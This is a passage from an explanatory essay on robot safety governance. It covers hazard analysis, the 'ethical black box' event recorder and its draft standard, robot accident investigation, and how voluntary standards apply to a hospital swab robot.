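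EHAZOP, the method that Menon and colleagues tried on Ari, can help a team find hazards it would otherwise miss. The team takes each function of the robot and asks what would happen if, for example, it happened earlier or later than the user expects, or if there were more or less of it. For the Munich robot, considering "less autonomy than the user expects" reveals that a patient may assume the robot checks the quality of the swab, when it does not. Considering "earlier" suggests that a patient may flinch if the arm moves before they are ready.

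The results of both methods depend on who takes part. Winfield and Winkle call ethical risk assessment subjective and note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust. They recommend involving users of different ages, genders and backgrounds. For a swab robot, these users should include frail patients and the technicians who will work the pedal.

### An event recorder for robots

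In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which investigators use to reconstruct crashes. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. It records the robot's sensor data, decisions and movements, with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

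Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for the device, which anyone may use without a fee. The recorder holds three kinds of record:

- One record describes the robot. It must include the robot's name, its maker, and the name and contact details of the person responsible for it.
- One record shows how many entries the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest.
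- The remaining records describe what the robot did. When the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

The draft thus puts the fifth Principle of Robotics into practice, since the log gives an investigator a name and a telephone number. The draft is much less strict about recording the robot's behaviour, and makes motor positions, touch readings, camera images, and the robot's decisions and reasons optional. A robot could meet the draft with a log that showed little more than the time. A hospital that buys a swab robot should therefore specify what the log must record, starting with the force on the swab, the operator's commands and the software version.

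The draft also offers weak protection against tampering. It calls for each record to end with a "non-cryptographic" checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents. This code reveals accidental damage, but someone who altered a record could compute a new code to match. If a maker might have to pay for an injury, the hospital should keep its own copy of the log, or the recorder should sign each record cryptographically.

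How long the recorder should keep its data depends on how long the harm takes to notice. For RoboTed, Winfield and Winkle thought a few hours would be enough, and flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours. A nosebleed is obvious immediately, but a missed infection may not be discovered for days or weeks, and the errors at Immensa went on for 41 days. Keeping data for longer would require little storage. If a swab robot recorded force 100 times a second for 108 seconds per test, at four bytes a reading, each test would take about 43 kilobytes. At 300 tests a day, a year's data would fit in less than 5 gigabytes.

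Privacy is a better reason to delete data. Boden and colleagues want care robots to keep personal data only for a limited time. A hospital can largely protect both privacy and accountability by quickly deleting images of the patient's face and keeping the force readings, which reveal little about the patient, until the deadline for legal claims has passed.

The draft covers only social robots, meaning intelligent service robots that interact with people. The accident researchers expected healthcare robots to need their own standard.

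### Investigating a robot accident

*Robot Accident Investigation* sets out how to use such a log. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They collect witness statements, physical evidence and the recorder's data, establish the facts, then draw a "why-because graph" that links each event to its causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

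Winfield and his co-authors illustrate the method with an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman with a robot at home, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but does not. A neighbour finds Rose on the floor, and a paramedic sees the robot moving about aimlessly.

The recorder shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's sensors. It had asked aloud for help, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. She had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because it used the same hub. A cleaner had wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

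The investigators treat the fall and the missing alarm as two accidents. They find that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions. They recommend adding a second communication channel, sending fault messages to an engineer instead of Rose, and no longer using disinfectant on the robot. A hospital in a pandemic has to disinfect its robots, so it could not follow the last recommendation, and makers would have to build sensors that withstand disinfectant.

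The method could also protect a technician from unfair blame when a swab robot causes a nosebleed. Suppose the log shows that the force rose past a safe level and injured the patient within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to press the stop pedal in time. The causes would then be the drifting sensor and the missing force limit, not the technician's slow reaction. Without the log, an inquiry would have to rely on the technician's account.

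Rose's case illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works, because the researchers invented both the accident and its causes. In 2020 they planned to test it with three staged accidents, probably involving a care robot, a robot toy and a self-driving vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators, and the organisers would compare the investigators' findings with the true causes.

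Aviation accident investigators work separately from anyone who assigns blame or liability, so that witnesses speak openly. This separation can conflict with accountability, but without it people may refuse to be interviewed, as Immensa did. A reasonable compromise would be to give the recorder's data to investigators, patients and courts, but keep what staff tell safety investigators out of disciplinary and legal proceedings.

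Winfield and his co-authors want an independent person to lead each investigation, working with independent experts on robots and on how people use them, a senior manager from the accident site, and an engineer from the manufacturer. UKHSA's inquiry into Immensa fell short of this because one of the agency's own directors chaired it. In 2020 Britain had no agency that specialised in robot accidents, and the researchers doubted that the regulators of care homes and workplaces had the necessary expertise.

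Counts of accidents can't replace such investigations, because a report of a death during robotic surgery doesn't show that the robot caused it. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites a study of FDA reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, which found 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures.

### No maximum level of autonomy

The standards and principles agree that people, not robots, must answer for what robots do. They give much less help with how far a robot's authority should extend:

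| Document | Who is responsible | Limit on autonomy | What people should record | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | People, who should define who it is | None as such; risk generally no higher than a person's | Changes in robots that learn | No, and nobody can claim compliance |
| Principles of Robotics | People; anyone should be able to find out who | None | The responsible person, perhaps in a register | No |
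| IEEE 7001, as planned in 2019 | People; logs help to establish who | Not its subject | Enough to explain decisions to five groups | Only if a regulator or contract requires it |
| Ethical black box draft | A named contact person | Not its subject | Times and the responsible person; decisions optional | No |

Neither the Principles nor the clause-by-clause account of BS 8611 gives a maximum autonomy level. This is sensible, since a delivery cart and a swab robot can have the same level of autonomy and very different risks. But it also means a hospital can't look up whether a robot may decide on its own that a patient is fit for a swab.

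Neither document has an emergency clause. BS 8611's comparison with a human operator partly makes up for this, because a surge changes what people can do. If exhausted technologists have less than a second per sample, software can easily match them. That is a reason to use the software, but it also lets a hospital justify almost any machine by understaffing the work first. A hospital that relies on the comparison should record which human it had in mind, how rested that person was and how much time they had, and should repeat the comparison when the surge ends.

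### Whether standards change what people do

Winfield describes four ways voluntary standards can come into use. Licensing authorities can require them, companies can use them to attract customers, professional bodies can press their members to follow them, and governments can make them a condition of public contracts. These routes are plausible, but adoption doesn't prove that patients are safer. Testing that would require comparing robots whose makers assessed ethical risks with similar robots whose makers did not.

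The evidence for the methods is also limited. RoboTed and Rose are fictional, and the five participants in the EHAZOP workshop were the paper's authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The field is also small, and Winfield co-wrote the Principles, the RoboTed assessment, the accident method and the draft for the recorder. Much of the case for these tools therefore comes from someone who helped make them.

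Experience with laboratory standards suggests that even firm requirements can fail, as they did at the Mayo Clinic and Immensa. A guide that nobody can claim to comply with is even easier to ignore.

Public contracts are probably the most promising of Winfield's routes, because the buyer can refuse to pay. Britain used this power to require laboratory accreditation after the Immensa errors. A health service could refuse to buy a swab robot without an ethical risk assessment, a force log and a named person accountable for the robot. Since no inspector can certify a robot against BS 8611, the health service would need its own staff who could read the assessment and reject a bad one.
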